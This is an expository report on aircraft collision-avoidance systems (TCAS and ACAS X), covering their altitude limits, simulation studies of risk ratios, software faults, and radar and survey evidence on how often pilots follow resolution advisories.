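TCAS can also be unavailable when it is needed. An airliner carries only one TCAS unit, and the BFU notes that the rules allowed an aircraft to fly for up to 10 days with it out of order. If the aircraft's own Mode S transponder fails, TCAS goes into standby. IATA and EUROCONTROL report that a number of aircraft fly every day in the core of European airspace with TCAS out of service or set to give traffic advisories only. The crews of these aircraft will not receive an RA.

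TCAS withholds some commands near the ground to avoid sending an aircraft into it. Below 1,450 feet it does not tell a crew to descend faster, below 1,100 feet it does not tell them to descend at all, and below about 1,000 feet it issues no RAs. These limits leave aircraft without full TCAS protection where traffic is often dense. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River in Washington. *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, a summary of findings by the NTSB, the US accident board, reports that the airliner's TCAS worked as designed, but the altitude limits prevented an RA that might have helped the crew avoid the collision. The NTSB has since criticised a bill that would make the FAA evaluate whether lower limits are feasible in ACAS Xa, a version of ACAS X, saying that such an evaluation does not fully carry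 out the board's recommendations.

Even above these limits, a command can conflict with terrain. TCAS measures the aircraft's height above the ground directly below but has no map of the hills ahead. The aircraft may also be unable to climb as commanded, although installers can block climb commands at high altitudes, or with certain flap and landing gear settings, where the aircraft climbs poorly.

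Warnings of a stall, windshear or approaching ground outrank an RA. An RA warns of a possible collision some seconds away, which the other crew may still prevent by following their own command, but no other crew can prevent a collision with the ground. In a stall, the wing has already lost much of its lift, so pulling the nose up to obey "climb" would make the stall worse and the aircraft would not climb. TCAS applies part of this ranking automatically by muting its spoken alerts while a windshear or ground proximity warning is active, so that the pilot does not hear two conflicting orders at once.

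## Simulated encounters: how much safety obedience buys

Regulators require crews to obey TCAS because they expect obedience to prevent more collisions than it causes. Collisions are too rare for anyone to confirm this by counting accidents. A 2002 European study assumed that airspace without TCAS would have three collisions per 100 million flight hours, or an average of 0.75 in 25 million hours. If TCAS removed two-thirds of the risk, that average would fall to 0.25, but the most likely count would be zero in both cases.

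Estimates of how much TCAS reduces collision risk come from simulation, because even a longer operating record would not measure it. Carpenter (2004), in *ACAS safety studies*, points out that someone would have to count collisions that did not happen. Once most airliners carry TCAS, it is also likely to be involved in any collision that does occur, whether or not it does more good than harm overall. Fowler and Thomas (2012), in *Safety Case for the Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, also call measuring the actual reduction in risk impractical.

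### Building encounters that never happened

An encounter model is a statistical description of how aircraft move when they come close together. Engineers fit it to radar recordings, then use it to generate as many artificial encounters as they need. Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, used a model of American airspace that their employer, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, had built from nine months of radar data. The data covered 24 million flight hours and 393,077 encounters, nearly all harmless. The model let either aircraft turn or change its vertical speed at any moment, whereas earlier models allowed only one manoeuvre per encounter.

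The team used importance sampling, which picks informative encounters more often than they really occur and then gives each one less weight. If a type of encounter is ten times as common in the sample as in the sky, each example gets a tenth of the weight. Purely random sampling would use most of the computing time on aircraft that pass safely.

The computer simulates each of the 500,000 sampled encounters several times. In one run neither aircraft has TCAS, in another only one has it, and in others both do. The simulated pilots either give the standard response that TCAS is designed for or ignore the resolution advisory (RA).

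The simulation counts near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. Aircraft that close miss each other only by luck. Raynaud and Arino (2006), in *Final report on the safety of ACAS II*, put the chance that an NMAC is an actual collision at about one in ten. The risk ratio is then

risk ratio = probability of an NMAC with TCAS ÷ probability of an NMAC without it.

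A perfect system would have a risk ratio of 0 percent and a useless one 100 percent. The ratio adds unresolved NMACs, which happen with or without TCAS, to induced NMACs, which TCAS causes. In 1993 an ICAO panel estimated that TCAS would typically resolve 93 out of 100 critical near misses and induce 4 new ones. The 7 unresolved and 4 induced give a risk ratio of 11 percent, assuming that pilots respond correctly and only one of the two aircraft has TCAS.

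Induced collisions make obedience harder to justify because they kill people who would have been safe without TCAS, whereas the people in an unresolved collision were already in danger. Requiring crews to obey means accepting some of these deaths to save more lives overall.

Arino, Carpenter and colleagues (2002), in *Final Report on Studies on the Safety of ACAS II in Europe*, estimated how many collisions TCAS would prevent and cause when about 63 percent of aircraft in European airspace had it. On their assumptions, a billion flight hours would bring 30 collisions without TCAS and about nine with it, including one or two caused by TCAS. The study was hardly neutral, since its main purpose was to support Europe's TCAS mandate, but it did call the risk of TCAS causing collisions "an issue requiring serious consideration".

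### When the other crew does not respond

Espindle and colleagues set their results for version 7, the software in use at the time of Überlingen, beside earlier results from two other encounter models. The risk ratios, in percent, are:

| Encounter model | Both crews obey | One crew ignores its RA | Other aircraft has no TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, early 1990s | 2.3 | 9.0 | 9.3 |
| Europe | 2.0 | 23.1 | 23.1 |
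| United States, 2008 | 1.6 | 9.9 | 12.5 |

If both crews obey, TCAS removes about 98 percent of the risk in all three models. If one crew does nothing, the remaining risk is four to twelve times as high, even though the other crew flies its command perfectly.

In the 2008 American model, when one crew ignores its RA, the unresolved part of the ratio rises from 1.3 to 5.4 percent and the induced part from 0.3 to 4.5 percent. So almost half of the danger to the crew that obeys comes from its own manoeuvre, which TCAS selected on the assumption that the other aircraft would manoeuvre too.

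In all three models, an equipped aircraft whose crew ignores TCAS gives other aircraft little or none of the extra protection that the equipment was meant to provide. Such a crew might even be more dangerous to others than a crew without TCAS. ICAO's 1997 performance standard allows a risk ratio of 18 percent against an aircraft without TCAS but 32 percent against an equipped aircraft whose pilot does not respond. Carpenter concludes that failing to follow an RA "positively screws the ACAS on the other aircraft". The table gives this only weak support, because the two figures are equal in the European model and the unequipped aircraft is slightly worse in the American models. The 2008 comparison is also uneven, because the unequipped aircraft reported their altitude in 100-foot steps and the equipped ones in 25-foot steps.

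### Slow responses and wrong ones

A crew can also obey too weakly. Arino and colleagues used flight recorder data to define a "slow" response, in which the pilot starts late, accelerates gently and never reaches the commanded vertical speed. They then simulated European traffic as it would be after the planned extension of the mandate to smaller aircraft. The risk ratio was 9.0 percent if every pilot with TCAS gave the standard response and 63.3 percent, seven times as high, if they all responded slowly. More than half of the higher figure was induced risk.

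An incomplete manoeuvre can be harmful. Suppose an aircraft is going to pass 200 feet below another and TCAS tells it to climb through the other's altitude and pass 300 feet above. A pilot who climbs only 200 feet ends up level with the other aircraft. TCAS avoids such crossings when it can, but in some encounters a crossing is the best option available.

A stronger response than the standard one lowered the ratio to 6.3 percent. The study did not recommend this, because larger deviations disrupt air traffic control.

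These figures describe the collision avoidance software, with everything else working perfectly. To estimate the effect in actual operations, Arino and colleagues combined them with the chances of other events, such as a pilot seeing the other aircraft or TCAS failing to track it. This let them compare what different habits would do for one pilot while everyone else behaved typically:

| The pilot's habit | Collision risk, as a percentage of the risk without TCAS |
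|---|---|
| Responds as typical pilots do | 27.8 |
| Always responds, with typical accuracy | 23.7 |
| Always responds accurately | 13.2 |
| Always responds, but slowly | 36.8 |
| Never responds | 45.8 |

Even pilots who never follow the instructions get some benefit, because the alerts prompt crews to look outside and talk to the controller. But pilots who follow every instruction accurately face less than half the risk that typical pilots do. Many of the inputs were expert judgements, so the ranking of pilots' response habits is more reliable than the exact percentages.

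This comparison is closer to the question of priority than the usual one between having TCAS and not having it. But a pilot who never responds is a poor substitute for the one defenders of human authority have in mind, who follows good commands and rejects bad ones.

Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, provide some evidence about how selective pilots are. They used radar records from large American airports to estimate how likely a pilot is to comply based on features of the encounter, such as whether the command reverses the aircraft's present climb or descent. They then simulated nearly four million dangerous encounters. The estimated collision risk was lowest when every pilot complied, higher when the simulation used an average compliance rate, and highest when each encounter had its own rate.

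The last increase happened because pilots tended to comply less often in the encounters where complying reduced the risk most. In an invented example, two kinds of encounter are equally common, with collision risks of 10 and 2 percent if the pilot does nothing and zero if the pilot complies. If pilots comply 66 percent of the time in both, the average remaining risk is 2.0 percent. If they comply 50 percent of the time in the dangerous kind and 82 percent in the safer kind, average compliance is still 66 percent, but the risk is 2.7 percent.

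If this pattern is real, pilots make things worse by choosing which TCAS advisories to follow. But Londner and Moss estimated compliance from mostly safe encounters, in which pilots may have had good reason to ignore TCAS, and applied that estimate to dangerous ones. A pilot who can see a real collision coming may behave differently. The result is evidence against trusting pilots' discretion, but it doesn't rule out that discretion sometimes helps.

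Pilots who fly the opposite of the command are a separate problem. Raynaud and Arino studied European airspace between about 29,000 and 41,000 feet, where airliners cruise 1,000 feet apart vertically. They expected all commercial aircraft there to have TCAS, and based their simulated pilots, some of whom did not respond at all, on recorded responses. TCAS cut the collision risk by a factor of about sixty, from 170 to about 3 per 10 billion flight hours. The induced risk, about a third of what remained, came from encounters in which one pilot manoeuvred against the RA. If all pilots followed their RAs instead of sometimes preferring a controller's late instruction, the protection would roughly double.

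One way to get better responses is to have the autopilot fly RAs. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European partnership for modernising air traffic management, has studied what would happen if this were done on every type of aircraft with TCAS, as it already is on some Airbuses. The gap between 63.3 and 9.0 percent suggests how much this could help where pilots are slow, though real pilots vary and few fleets would be as bad as the simulated one.

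### Why the estimates differ so much

Published risk ratios range from about 1 percent to over 30 percent, partly because some studies include human error and others don't. In the 1980s MITRE, a research organisation working on the early American system, predicted that TCAS would cut the risk to about 5 percent of its level without the system if every aircraft reported its altitude. The figure was 35.5 percent in a 1995 British study that examined human error closely.

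The results also depend on the airspace. In the 2008 American model, 60 to 75 percent of aircraft in encounters fly level, compared with 35 to 55 percent in the European model. A sudden change in the intruder's vertical speed makes the projection TCAS relies on less accurate. For encounters with aircraft without TCAS, Espindle and colleagues found a risk ratio of 10.8 percent if the intruder was level and 16.1 percent if it was not.

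The absolute numbers are even less reliable. The 2008 model implies one NMAC per 20,000 flight hours without TCAS, more than 150 times the rate that Arino and colleagues assumed for Europe. American airspace has more light aircraft flying by sight, but that hardly explains such a large gap. Carpenter warns that the risk ratio is sensitive to the assumed underlying rate, so a ratio from one airspace cannot simply be applied to another.

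The estimates don't show that TCAS is always right. Carpenter adds that the studies give pilots no basis for guessing when it will be wrong, so pilots' discretion is worth little.

### Faults in software that crews had to obey

Simulation also revealed dangerous faults in the TCAS software. In the early 1990s, there was a close encounter about once a month in which one pilot followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. Analysis then showed that close encounters could also happen when both pilots obeyed TCAS. According to Carpenter, this seems to be why people took the problem seriously, since it had been easy to blame the pilot who disobeyed. The United States required a corrected version, 6.04A.

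In a related fault, version 7 sometimes reversed its advisories late or not at all. European analysts found the fault by modelling in early 2000, more than two years before Überlingen, and monitoring later found real cases in Europe, Japan and the United States. The fault could also appear when the other aircraft had no TCAS, so it would have remained even if every crew had obeyed its advisories.

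Version 7 also had a poorly worded command. It used the spoken command "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" to tell crews, among other things, to climb or descend more slowly. A green bar on the display marked the speed to aim for, but the command did not specify whether to increase or reduce vertical speed. EUROCONTROL's monitoring from 2001 to 2005 found that an unexpectedly high number of pilots did the opposite of what TCAS instructed, for example climbing faster. Requiring pilots to obey TCAS does not prevent this error, because crews who misunderstand the command believe they are following it.

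Version 7.1 improved the reversal logic and replaced these speed-reducing commands with "Level off, level off". Espindle and colleagues estimated the following changes in risk ratio, in percent:

| Situation in the 2008 US model | Version 7 | Version 7.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both crews obey | 1.61 | 1.59 |
| One crew ignores its RA | 9.85 | 9.61 |
| Other aircraft has no TCAS | 12.46 | 12.29 |

The average gain is tiny because most encounters never involve the faulty logic. In the European model, the new reversal logic alone reduced the ratio from 23.1 to 20.2 percent when one crew did not respond, a much larger improvement.

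For a decision to upgrade, it is more useful to ask how often the new version does better than the old and how often it does worse. With one unresponsive crew, version 7.1 prevented 187 NMACs per billion flight hours that version 7 would have allowed, and caused 6.3 that version 7 would have avoided. That is about 30 to 1. (The study's text gives the ratio as 3.7, which does not fit its own figures.)

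Version 7 had let crews keep climbing or descending slowly, partly to help them stay closer to their clearances, and some worried that levelling off would bring them into conflict with a third aircraft. To check this, Espindle and colleagues simulated 518 real encounters near Boston in which TCAS had given the old command. The simulation reproduced the command in only 111 of these, and the new wording would have changed 28 of them. Vertical separation from the intruder stayed the same or increased in 27 of the 28, and fell by about 50 feet in the other one. None of the 49 other aircraft nearby triggered a new RA. The result is reassuring, but 28 encounters around one city cannot rule out a rare problem.

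EU Regulation 1332/2011 required version 7.1 on turbine aircraft heavier than 5,700 kilograms or with more than 19 passenger seats. New aircraft needed it from March 2012 and existing ones by December 2015, nearly sixteen years after analysts found the reversal fault.

Carpenter had complained in 2004 that strict software standards obstructed improvements to TCAS. He argued that a programming error was far less likely to make the system fail than a geometry it could not handle or pilots ignoring it. He has a point about the relative risks, but a programming error, unlike one pilot's mistake, would affect every aircraft with the same software.

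The known fault gave crews no more reason to disobey TCAS, because they could not tell when they were in one of the affected encounters. But it gave the authorities a heavier duty. They had told pilots to follow TCAS even against their own judgement and the controller's, so only the authorities could correct its mistakes, and they took more than a decade to do so.

### ACAS X: calculating the commands in advance

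TCAS follows a long set of rules that engineers wrote and revised by hand. In *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson describe these rules as difficult to modify and poorly suited to new kinds of surveillance data. For its successor, ACAS X, designers instead assign a very high penalty to a collision and smaller penalties to alerts and other disruptions, and a computer works out which command has the lowest expected penalty in each situation.

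The method is dynamic programming. A situation, or state *s*, includes the difference in altitude, both vertical speeds, the time left before the aircraft meet and the command now in force. For each possible action *a*, such as "climb" or no alert, a probabilistic model gives the chance *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that the aircraft will be in state *s*′ a second later. The lowest expected cost from state *s* onward is

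*J*(*s*) = min over *a* of [ *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *J*(*s*′) ],

where *c*(*s*, *a*) is the immediate cost and the sum runs over all the states that could follow. The computer begins at the moment when the aircraft meet, where it knows which states are collisions, and works backwards one second at a time. It stores the results in a table. In flight, ACAS X estimates the current state and looks up the cheapest action.

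Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an alert a penalty of 5, and there is a 70 percent chance the other aircraft will level off in the next few seconds and remove the danger. The expected penalty for alerting now is 5 for the alert plus 2 for a small remaining risk of collision, or 7 in all. Waiting carries no penalty if the danger passes. If it does not, ACAS X must alert late. If late alerts fail 1 percent of the time, the expected penalty for waiting is 0.3 × (5 + 10) = 4.5, so ACAS X should wait. If they fail 3 percent of the time, the expected penalty is 0.3 × (5 + 30) = 10.5, so it should alert at once.

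How often late alerts fail depends largely on the pilot. If a table assumes that pilots respond promptly, the system alerts later, which spares crews some unnecessary alerts but puts slow crews at greater risk. Londner and Moss raise a similar problem about direction. Software may choose "descend" because it gives more separation when pilots comply, although "climb" would be safer if they are more likely to follow it. Designing for how pilots actually respond seems sensible, but the table then depends on behaviour that training, or experience with ACAS X itself, may change.

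Holland and colleagues report that the first aim was to increase safety and reduce alerts at the same time. There is plenty of room to reduce alerts. Londner and Moss cite an analysis of American radar data, which found that 51 percent of TCAS RAs occurred when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet of altitude. Fewer needless alerts might also make crews more willing to obey the rest, a benefit that a simulation with fixed pilot behaviour would not capture.

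The tables are large, which makes them hard to store on small aircraft. For ACAS Xu, the version for drones, researchers have trained neural networks to approximate the table in far less memory. A network could behave well on every input that engineers test and badly on one in between, so researchers have used automated solvers to prove that certain outputs are impossible across whole ranges of inputs. Such a proof covers only the properties that someone specified, and does not show that the sensors are accurate or that the penalties used to compute the original table were sensible.

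In 2018, standards bodies in the United States and Europe published specifications for ACAS Xa, the version for airliners. European rules now accept it as well as version 7.1.

### Below the floor of the simulations

The American model of 2008 and the European models all cover only encounters at 1,000 feet or higher. The airliner and the Army helicopter that collided over the Potomac in January 2025 were at about 300 feet, where TCAS gives no RAs and can reduce the risk only through traffic advisories. A risk ratio of 2 percent therefore does not apply to that accident.

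Lower limits would extend its protection, but the balance of benefit and harm changes near the ground. "Descend" commands are not available there, so two aircraft can no longer separate by moving in opposite directions, and one must make most of the altitude change. Unnecessary RAs are also more disruptive, since a climb command on final approach forces the crew to abandon the landing. In American data, 12 percent of RAs already occur on approaches to parallel runways, where aircraft fly close together by design.

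ACAS X could make new limits easier to design, because engineers can change the penalties and recompute the table. They would still need an encounter model that includes landing airliners, helicopter routes and pilots' likely responses at a few hundred feet. The bill on ACAS Xa would require an evaluation of lower limits, and the history of version 7.1 gives the NTSB good reason to want more than that.

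## Radar records and simulator trials: what pilots do with advisories

Simulations can estimate how much less TCAS helps when pilots respond slowly or not at all, but only records of real flights can show how pilots actually respond. Radar provides these records. When TCAS issues a resolution advisory (RA), the aircraft's Mode S transponder reports it to any radar station that interrogates the aircraft, and the station also tracks the aircraft's altitude.

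Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, analysed a year of these recordings for EUROCONTROL. The recordings covered more than nine million flight hours in the crowded airspace of western and central Europe and included over a million encounters in which two aircraft came fairly close. At least one aircraft received an RA in 1,084 of these encounters, and both did in 172. The argument that crews must obey RAs to stay coordinated with each other therefore applied directly to about one in six of the encounters with an RA. In the rest, either the geometry called for an RA for only one aircraft, or the other aircraft had no TCAS.

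Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's going on up there?*, an article on the first edition of the study, counted one RA for every 6,567 flight hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 700 hours a year gets one about every nine years, so nearly all practice has to come from training.

The analysis excluded RAs shorter than 8 seconds, which may end before a pilot can respond, leaving 1,176 first RAs. Of these, 144 only limited vertical speed, and Michalski and Drozdowski could not judge the responses because the transponder messages do not include the limit.

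### Two ways to judge a response

The study's best-known figures come from its first edition, published in October 2020. That edition covered 1,184 RAs, according to FlightGlobal. Eight seconds after the RA, 38 percent of crews had followed it, 24 percent had responded too weakly, 34 percent were going the opposite way and 4 percent had responded too strongly. The international federations of pilots and air traffic controllers, IFALPA and IFATCA, repeated the 38 and 34 percent figures in a joint statement, *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, and called the trend "alarming". Later editions removed some duplicates, which hardly changed the percentages, and added a second way of judging responses, which changed them a great deal.

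The original method for assessing compliance, now called Method A, uses only the aircraft's vertical speed at a fixed time after the resolution advisory. In Drozdowski's *TCAS pilot compliance assessment based on radar data* (2020), a climb of between 1,200 and 2,200 feet per minute counts as following a "climb" command, a faster climb as excessive and a slower one as too weak. An aircraft that is still descending counts as going the opposite way.

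Method A can penalise a pilot who responds exactly as the designers of TCAS expected. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet per minute when TCAS issues an RA to climb. The pilot makes the standard response, which is to react after five seconds and then accelerate upwards at 0.25 g. This changes the vertical speed by about 480 feet per minute every second. Eight seconds after the RA, the vertical speed has changed by about 1,450 feet per minute and the aircraft is still descending slightly, so Method A classes the response as opposite. The aircraft would not reach a climb rate of 1,200 feet per minute until about 10.6 seconds after the RA.

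Even from level flight, the standard response takes 8.1 seconds to reach the full 1,500 feet per minute, though a pilot who responds this way still passes within Method A's tolerance. Radar delay also gives crews a little extra time, because an RA may begin up to three seconds before the radar receives notice of it. The check at "8 seconds" can therefore come as late as 11 seconds after the RA begins.

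Method B asks whether the vertical speed has changed as much as it should have by that moment, given how fast the aircraft was climbing or descending at the start. It measures this against the standard response and accepts errors of 300 feet per minute in the radar data. A response counts as opposite only if the vertical speed has moved in the wrong direction. Edition 2.2, of February 2022, gives both sets of results for first RAs after 8 seconds, in percent:

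| Response | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38 | 55 |
| Too weak | 24 | 31 |
| No measurable response | not separated | 9 |
| Opposite | 34 | 1 |
| Excessive | 5 | 4 |

(The Method B totals leave out some of the shorter commands to level off, but including them changes no figure by more than one percentage point.)

Most of the "opposite" responses, which made up a third of the total, were late rather than in the wrong direction, so they are not evidence that pilots misunderstand or defy TCAS on a huge scale. Many of the aircraft were climbing or descending at over 2,000 feet per minute when TCAS told them to level off, and had not finished levelling off when their response was checked. Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that Method A counts too many opposite responses and would like to settle the question with flight recorder data, which airlines have but rarely share. SKYbrary's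 *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool*, an online calculator for checking a response after the event, uses only Method B.

Method B is fairer, and it still finds that 45 percent of crews did not fly the RA correctly.

### Which commands crews follow

The average hides a large difference between commands. The percentages of first RAs that crews followed, again from edition 2.2, are:

| Command | Method A, 8 s | Method A, 12 s | Method A, 16 s | Method B, 8 s | Method B, 12 s |
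|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 22 | 21 | 14 | 30 | 21 |
| Descend | 25 | 31 | 23 | 34 | 31 |
| Level off, usually from a descent | 42 | 68 | 70 | 69 | 68 |
| Level off, usually from a climb | 44 | 58 | 58 | 62 | 57 |
| All | 38 | 55 | 58 | 55 | 54 |

Each check covers only the RAs still in force, so the samples shrink at later checks under each method. Only 42 "climb" commands lasted 16 seconds, and the fall from 22 to 14 percent does not show that crews gave up following them. Overall, opposite responses under Method A fell from 34 percent at 8 seconds to 17 percent at 12 and 11 percent at 16, which fits the explanation that most of them were late responses. Excessive responses rose from 5 to 20 percent.

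Commands to level off made up 65 percent of the RAs, and their better results probably overstate how often crews followed them. Typically, the crew already planned to level off 1,000 feet above or below the other aircraft. If the crew ignores TCAS and levels off as planned, radar may record them as complying a few seconds later.

"Climb" and "descend" are a better test, because they usually require a manoeuvre the crew had not planned. About 30 percent of crews followed them and roughly 40 percent responded too weakly. According to IFALPA's *TCAS pilot training issues*, an aircraft flying level at 500 knots needs to raise its nose only about two degrees to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. Because the change is so small, a pilot used to flying smoothly could easily stop a little short of the commanded rate and believe they had complied.

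Slowness does not explain why some crews did nothing. Under Method B, 63 crews told to climb or descend had shown no measurable response after 8 seconds. In the next 4 seconds, 22 of those commands ended. Of the other 41 crews, only one had begun to comply by 12 seconds, and only weakly, while four had begun to go the wrong way. Most of these pilots had presumably decided not to respond or had not understood that they needed to.

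Crews in level flight followed advisories least often. TCAS issued climb or descend commands to 38 level aircraft, and only two crews followed them, while 24 showed no response. Among aircraft already climbing or descending, 36 percent followed. The sample is small, but it is relevant to Überlingen, where both aircraft were flying level when they received their RAs.

Crews also did badly when TCAS changed an RA. It strengthened or reversed 29 of the first RAs, which normally means the first command was not giving enough separation. Under Method A, 18 of these crews then responded too weakly or went the wrong way after 8 seconds.

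Airline crews followed RAs most often, at 59 percent under Method B, compared with 51 percent for cargo crews, 41 percent for military and other crews and 40 percent for business jet crews. The cargo sample had just 35 RAs, too few to rank it reliably. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* (2021) gives 58.7 percent from an April 2021 edition, almost the same as the result for airlines alone. Six percent of airline crews made no response, compared with 16 percent of business jet crews. The rates of following RAs were similar for aircraft registered outside Europe (52 percent) and in Europe (55 percent).

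In two weeks of data on 122,068 airline flights, 0.6 percent of flights had TCAS set to give only traffic advisories for at least five minutes at or above about 10,000 feet, and another 1.4 percent had it switched off, out of service or not installed. Michalski and Drozdowski think crews selected the wrong mode on most flights in the first group. Both percentages are small compared with the proportion of crews who received an RA and did not fly it correctly.

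### Whether the wrong response did harm

To see whether compliance made a difference, Michalski and Drozdowski looked at the vertical distance between the aircraft at the closest point of approach. They used only encounters where the aircraft passed within one nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically, and where the aircraft received a single RA. Under Method B, the average distances after a command to climb or descend were:

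| Response | After "climb" (feet) | Cases | After "descend" (feet) | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 625 | 2 | 393 | 5 |
| Too weak | none | 0 | 336 | 3 |
| No response | 297 | 17 | 250 | 9 |
| Opposite | 129 | 1 | 69 | 1 |

The order is what one would expect if obeying advisories helps. But seven obedient crews are too few to confirm a safety benefit, although Michalski and Drozdowski say the order does. The encounters may also have differed before anyone responded, and nobody knows how far apart the aircraft would have passed without TCAS. The clearest warning comes from the crews who did nothing, one of which passed another aircraft with only 24 feet of vertical separation, though possibly at a safe horizontal distance.

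The pattern was reversed for commands to level off from a climb. Under Method A, the "opposite" responses ended with an average separation of 872 feet and the correct ones with 615 feet. This doesn't justify disobeying an RA, because crews that responded late were often going to level off 1,000 feet from the other aircraft anyway, and the closest point may come long after the RA.

Radar records are therefore much better for measuring how well pilots follow advisories than for measuring safety. The evidence that weak or missing responses cause collisions still comes mainly from the simulations.

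### What pilots report

IATA and EUROCONTROL surveyed pilots at the end of 2016 and received 3,800 responses. SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey* reports that about 36 percent of the pilots had received at least one RA in the previous five years. Of those, 15 percent had been involved in an event where the crew did not follow the RA or did not follow it as commanded. Allowing for pilots with several RAs, the analysts estimated that crews do not follow about 11 percent of RAs. Earlier estimates from other sources ranged from 1 to 35 percent.

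Eleven percent looks hard to reconcile with the 45 percent that Method B found on radar. Blajev and Drozdowski, in *TCAS RA not followed*, give a breakdown of what the pilots in the survey did instead. Applying it to the 11 percent gives a rough comparison, in percent of all RAs:

| What the crew did | Pilots' survey | Radar, Method B |
|---|---|---|
| No response | 5 | 9 |
| Too weak | 4 | 31 |
| Too strong | 1 | 4 |
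| Opposite | 1 | 1 |
| Total not flown correctly | 11 | 45 |

Most of the gap comes from weak responses. A pilot who climbs at 900 feet per minute after a "climb" command will probably remember following it. The two sources differ little on refusals and wrong turns. Volunteers may also remember their better moments, or be more interested in TCAS than other pilots.

The survey also covered other kinds of airspace and included pilots from about 90 countries. Forty-six percent of the RAs that pilots reported not following came below 3,000 feet, compared with 14 percent of those they followed. In the European radar data, only about 3 percent of first RAs that required a change of vertical speed came that low. In one example from Blajev and Drozdowski, the crew of a Fokker 100 on final approach ignored RAs caused by a helicopter crossing the approach path.

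Pilots' reasons help explain why they do not always follow RAs. In 45 percent of cases, they did not follow the RA because they could see the other aircraft or were already avoiding it. In 15 percent, the RA ended before they could respond, and in 11 percent they were close to the ground. Only 5 percent said they did not trust TCAS. Seeing the other aircraft was the most common reason at every altitude. The radar data cast some doubt on the belief that pilots mainly ignore RAs at low altitude. Above 29,000 feet, Method A classed 50 of 68 responses to "climb" and "descend" as too weak.

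SKYbrary considers that crews might have had legitimate reasons in about 38 percent of the cases in which they did not follow an RA. Some of these cases fall under ICAO's exception for the safety of the aircraft, because the crew was near terrain, had a more urgent warning or could not make the aircraft perform as commanded. SKYbrary also accepts not following RAs that were very short, false or issued on approaches to closely spaced runways. On these figures, crews would have had an acceptable reason for not following about 4 percent of all RAs and no acceptable reason for about 7 percent. This split relies on the pilots' own accounts and on SKYbrary's rule that seeing the other aircraft is not a valid reason, which is stricter than the FAA's guidance.

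An incident in November 2011 shows why the stricter rule makes sense when both aircraft have TCAS. A controller who had trouble reading altitude labels cleared a Finnair Boeing 757 to descend towards a Thomas Cook 757. The Finnair crew received a TCAS advisory to climb but kept descending, and reported keeping the other aircraft in sight throughout. The Thomas Cook crew had correctly begun to descend, and their TCAS then had to reverse its command to a climb. The Finnair crew may have judged the distance well, but their decision forced the other crew to make a second manoeuvre.

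In June 2011, a controller's error put a Germanwings Airbus and a Hahn Air business jet on conflicting tracks over Switzerland. The Hahn Air crew received a TCAS command to climb but followed the controller's clearance to descend, as one of the crews had done at Überlingen nine years earlier. The aircraft passed 0.6 nautical miles apart horizontally and 50 feet apart vertically, and neither crew saw the other aircraft. Both Hahn Air pilots were managers at the company, whose procedures required them to follow TCAS, and investigators could not explain why they descended.

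Training seems to help, though the survey only shows a correlation. Among pilots who followed their RA, 75 percent had trained on TCAS within the past six months, compared with 64 percent of those who did not follow it. Pilots who followed their RA were also less likely to have been warned that an RA exercise was coming. Simulator trials give better evidence because they can compare trained and untrained pilots directly. Fleming, Pritchett and colleagues (2013) found that a training programme reduced overly aggressive responses. *Training pilots for collision avoidance within a realistic operating context* reports that practice with a simulated controller increased compliance when TCAS and the controller disagreed.

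### Letting the autopilot fly the advisory

An autopilot could remove errors such as weak and late responses. Airbus offers a function called AP/FD TCAS, named after the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer. A traffic advisory arms the function. If an RA follows, the autopilot aims for a vertical speed 200 feet per minute inside the edge of the range that TCAS marks in green, maneuvering gently to avoid injuring passengers. Once TCAS announces that the aircraft is clear of conflict, the autopilot returns it to the crew's selected altitude at 1,000 feet per minute.

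The crew can take over at any time. The pilot can disconnect the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre by hand with the flight director's guidance, or disconnect the flight director too and follow the green range on the vertical speed display, as on an aircraft without the function. The crew must use the second method if the function fails to engage, so Airbus recommends training pilots in both methods.

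Under the ordinary procedure, pilots must carry out the advisory themselves, so a distracted pilot who does nothing fails to comply. With AP/FD TCAS engaged, the aircraft follows the advisory automatically unless the pilot deliberately overrides it.

Blajev and Drozdowski found only three existing safeguards that could prevent crews from failing to follow RAs, each useful in a small number of situations. Only one, having the autopilot or flight director guide the manoeuvre, could limit the consequences of such a failure. IFALPA and IFATCA likewise advise crews whose autopilot can fly RAs to leave it connected and watch it closely. Pilots' representatives therefore supported letting the autopilot fly the RA, as long as the pilot could stop it.

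Adoption has been slow on older aircraft. Airbus has installed the function on all its A350s and A380s, on new A330s since April 2012 and on new A320-family aircraft since February 2017. But by September 2021 it was active on only slightly more than 30 percent of the A320s and A330s in service. Some of the others already had the necessary equipment and needed only to have the function activated.

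Airbus also examined more than 130,000 flights by A350s and A380s and found that crews left the autopilot on in 91 percent of RAs, which it takes as a sign of confidence. The number of RAs may be quite small, about 160 if the flights averaged eight hours and RAs were as frequent as in the European radar data. Leaving the autopilot on also does not prove that the aircraft ended up farther apart. The radar study cannot settle this, since it did not separate aircraft with the function from those without it.

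### What happened in the simulator

Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, tested airline pilots in a flight simulator with a working TCAS while a controller directed their aircraft in a busy stream of arrivals at Dallas-Fort Worth. The researchers urged the pilots to use their best judgement, so the experiments measured what pilots chose to do when TCAS was one of several sources of information.

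The pilots complied fully in 68 percent of the runs. On average they complied for 96.6 percent of a resolution advisory's (RA's) duration, so most lapses must have been short. Changes to the traffic display made no significant difference, but training was effective. An automatic response to RAs increased full compliance overall. However, Pritchett and Fleming report that it greatly reduced the percentage of time the aircraft complied in crossing climbs, where the RA requires a climb through the other aircraft's altitude.

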